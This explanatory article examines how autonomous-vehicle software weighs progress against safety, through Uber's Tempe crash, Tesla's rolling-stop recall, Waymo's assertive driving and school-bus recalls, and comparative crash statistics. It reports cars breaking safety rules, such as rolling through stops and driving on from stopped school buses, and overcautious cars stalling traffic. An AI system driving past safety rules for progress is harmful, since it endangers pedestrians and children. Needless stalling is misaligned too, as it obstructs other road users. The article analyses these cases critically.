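| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Disengaged when the safety operator took the wheel |

The small drop in speed before the alert was for a right turn the car had already planned.

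Before braking became an issue, failures of perception and prediction unrelated to comfort had used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds of warning. The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, and had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or with a jerk above 5 m/s³. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

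If the car could still avoid the collision within both limits after the pause, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber's engineers had written this behaviour as a rule, but a planner with a fixed collision penalty can end up doing much the same, as in the earlier example of an obstacle at 25 m.

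The jerk limit was probably more restrictive than the braking limit. Braking at 7 m/s² is far harder than passengers find comfortable, but a jerk of 5 m/s³ is close to the 4.13 m/s³ that nuPlan's comfort check allows. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s².

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from Herzberg when the pause began. If it had started braking immediately, within its limits on braking and jerk, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h. With the same maximum braking but no jerk limit, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h. These rough figures assume the brakes respond instantly. Removing the one-second pause would probably have helped only a little if the jerk limit had stayed in place.

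Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was in control. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 s before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to step clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo and Uber said the system was switched off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands.

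### Was the braking limited for comfort?

Uber told investigators that it introduced the pause because of false alarms. If the software detected a hazard that didn't exist, the car might brake or swerve violently. Uber said it disabled emergency braking to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog USA (2018).

The concern about unnecessary braking was reasonable. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

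The evidence for a comfort motive comes from Business Insider, which interviewed current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself.

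The engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, though the timing suggests there may have been another. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator didn't take over in time and other drivers weren't paying attention. An employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. Both motives could have played a part, since false alarms are uncomfortable as well as dangerous.

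The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It accepted that a brief pause before braking can be reasonable in an experimental system, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous.

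After the crash, Uber removed the pause, let the car brake hard to soften an impact and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. By the same rough calculation, immediate braking under the new limit would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph (40 km/h).

Uber also improved the car's perception and prediction. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. With that much warning, the car could have braked much more gently.

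The Tempe crash shows that Uber's limits on hard braking, which were meant to avoid unnecessary manoeuvres, reduced safety. It is not evidence that the software had a comfort reward that outweighed a person's life.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's case is simpler, because the company described the behaviour as intentional. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) contains Tesla's account of a feature called "rolling stop". (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the United States.) The feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping, under these conditions:

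- The driver had enabled the feature through a profile setting.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla had therefore put progress above the rule to stop, but below the safety of any road user the car detected. One condition was that no cyclist was nearby, so if the software failed to detect a cyclist, the car could skip the full stop that would have given it more time to detect them.

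Rolling through at 9 km/h saves only about 1.3 s compared with stopping and speeding up again, assuming the car brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s². The filing doesn't include Tesla's reason for wanting the feature.

Tesla introduced the rolling-stop feature in October 2020 and decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said there had been "no safety issues", as Claims Journal (2022) reported. The lack of known crashes is hard to judge without knowing how many rolling stops the cars made.

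The profile setting also let customers influence how the car weighed progress against caution. The Drive reported that cars set to the "Average" or "Assertive" profile could make rolling stops. According to CarExpert, cars set to "Assertive" also kept a shorter gap to the car ahead and changed lanes more often. A firmer ride mostly affects the passengers who choose it, but a shorter gap or a rolling stop also puts other people at risk.

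The regulator still had concerns after Tesla disabled the feature, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with its "Full Self-Driving Beta" software. Fortune (2023) gives examples from the recall notice, including incomplete stops and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Unlike the rolling-stop filing, these examples don't show whether Tesla intended the behaviour.

### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

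Overcautious cars can also be a hazard. In January 2023, a Waymo car stopped in a San Francisco junction just before 9 a.m. and held up traffic until staff came to move it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that Waymo's cars stop for safety reasons and that such events were infrequent for the distance they drove. The problem had not disappeared by December 2025. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph from that month of a Waymo car halted on a San Francisco road during a power cut.

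Simulators penalise slow driving partly for this reason. Waymo has also been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", according to Chris Ludwick, a senior product director at the company, quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Ludwick said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco's busy traffic, and that cars that are too passive disrupt other road users.

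Ludwick also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry would cross the line to get around it. Waymo's cars now do the same. Waymo has evidently decided that keeping traffic moving sometimes matters more than obeying the line, but it hasn't published how the car decides when to cross.

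Bindley collected accounts of the new behaviour. Police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. A pedestrian said a car started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. One regular passenger had once been stuck in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car. The passenger now liked taking Waymo downtown, but said the cars sometimes passed others very closely.

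Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific violations, so it is unclear which came from the push for assertiveness and which were mistakes. For example, one person Bindley interviewed had heard of a car rolling through a stop sign, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully at them.

The Next Web (2026) reported in May that NHTSA was investigating Avride, a partner of Uber, after 16 crashes in four months in Dallas. The regulator was concerned that Avride's cars appeared over-assertive. The investigation is about how the cars drive and is not evidence of what Avride's developers rewarded in training.

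### Driving off from a stopped school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped as required, then drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could drive on while waiting for a school bus. The software had features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way.

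Those features had existed before without causing this problem. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes indicated that it was blocking a priority vehicle. The change to prediction therefore altered the effect of a priority elsewhere in the software, although the priority itself stayed the same.

This is the clearest public evidence of a Waymo car putting movement ahead of a safety rule. But the movement was meant to help another vehicle, and the filing mentions no reward for the car's own progress. No public evidence ties these violations to a progress term or to the push for assertiveness, although the violations and the push happened in the same months.

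Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that moving out of the way would no longer take priority over waiting for the bus. In December, it formally recalled the software, which had run on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the 12 citations are about one per 1.2 million miles, or 1.9 million km. The rate of violations was probably higher, because not every violation leads to a citation. Even so, a fault this rare is very unlikely to appear in a benchmark. The 12,000 four-second scenes in NAVSIM's test set add up to only 13 hours of driving, and neither version of its score has a term for school buses.

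### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

School districts recorded many of the known violations. Austin's district counted 19, and in one a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more. According to The Robot Report, five of the Austin incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, which is running its own investigation, lists further Austin incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the last cars received the update.

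Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and almost a year passed between the update and the query. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that the cars got worse. Still, a complete fix should have left almost no incidents with the same cause. The later ones may have a different cause, and the query is meant to establish whether they do.

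The query is not a finding of a defect, and Waymo says it has received no citations for this since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If that is right, a later change may have fixed the problem, but citations also depend on how often buses are running and how closely anyone checks.

### Slowing down without stopping

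Two other Waymo recalls in 2026 also involved cars that kept going when they should have stopped. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road. In June, it recalled software that could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and, in NHTSA's words, "continue driving at speed".

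In the flood case, the car had detected the danger, so the fault was at least partly in how it responded. Stopping in a live lane on a fast road is also dangerous, so a designer could have good reasons to discourage it. In the construction case, the planned remedy includes teaching the software to detect when it is in a construction zone, which suggests a perception problem. A reward for progress could have contributed to either fault, but so could ordinary mistakes in perception or hand-written rules.

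NHTSA is also investigating a crash on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to The Next Web, the regulator is examining whether the car drove carefully enough given the school, the crossing guard and the double-parked vehicles.

### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record looks much better than these cases might suggest. In December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers, as Bindley notes, and said its cars had driven 100 million miles (161 million km) without a human driver. That month it also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

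These are the company's own figures, and such comparisons depend on measuring human drivers on similar roads and in similar conditions. Zipper (2026) argues in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that the answer isn't yet known. The distance driven so far is too short to compare death rates. More than 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over roughly 3 trillion miles of driving, so human drivers would average only one or two deaths in 100 million miles.

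Still, a 91% reduction in serious crashes would be hard to explain by differences in roads alone, and it is strong evidence against the idea that Waymo's objectives make its cars reckless overall. It is weaker evidence about the more assertive driving, because Waymo's cars had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August software release and the incidents that Bindley dates to that autumn.

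Crash rates also exclude violations that happen not to cause a collision, including all the school-bus violations in Waymo's recall filing.
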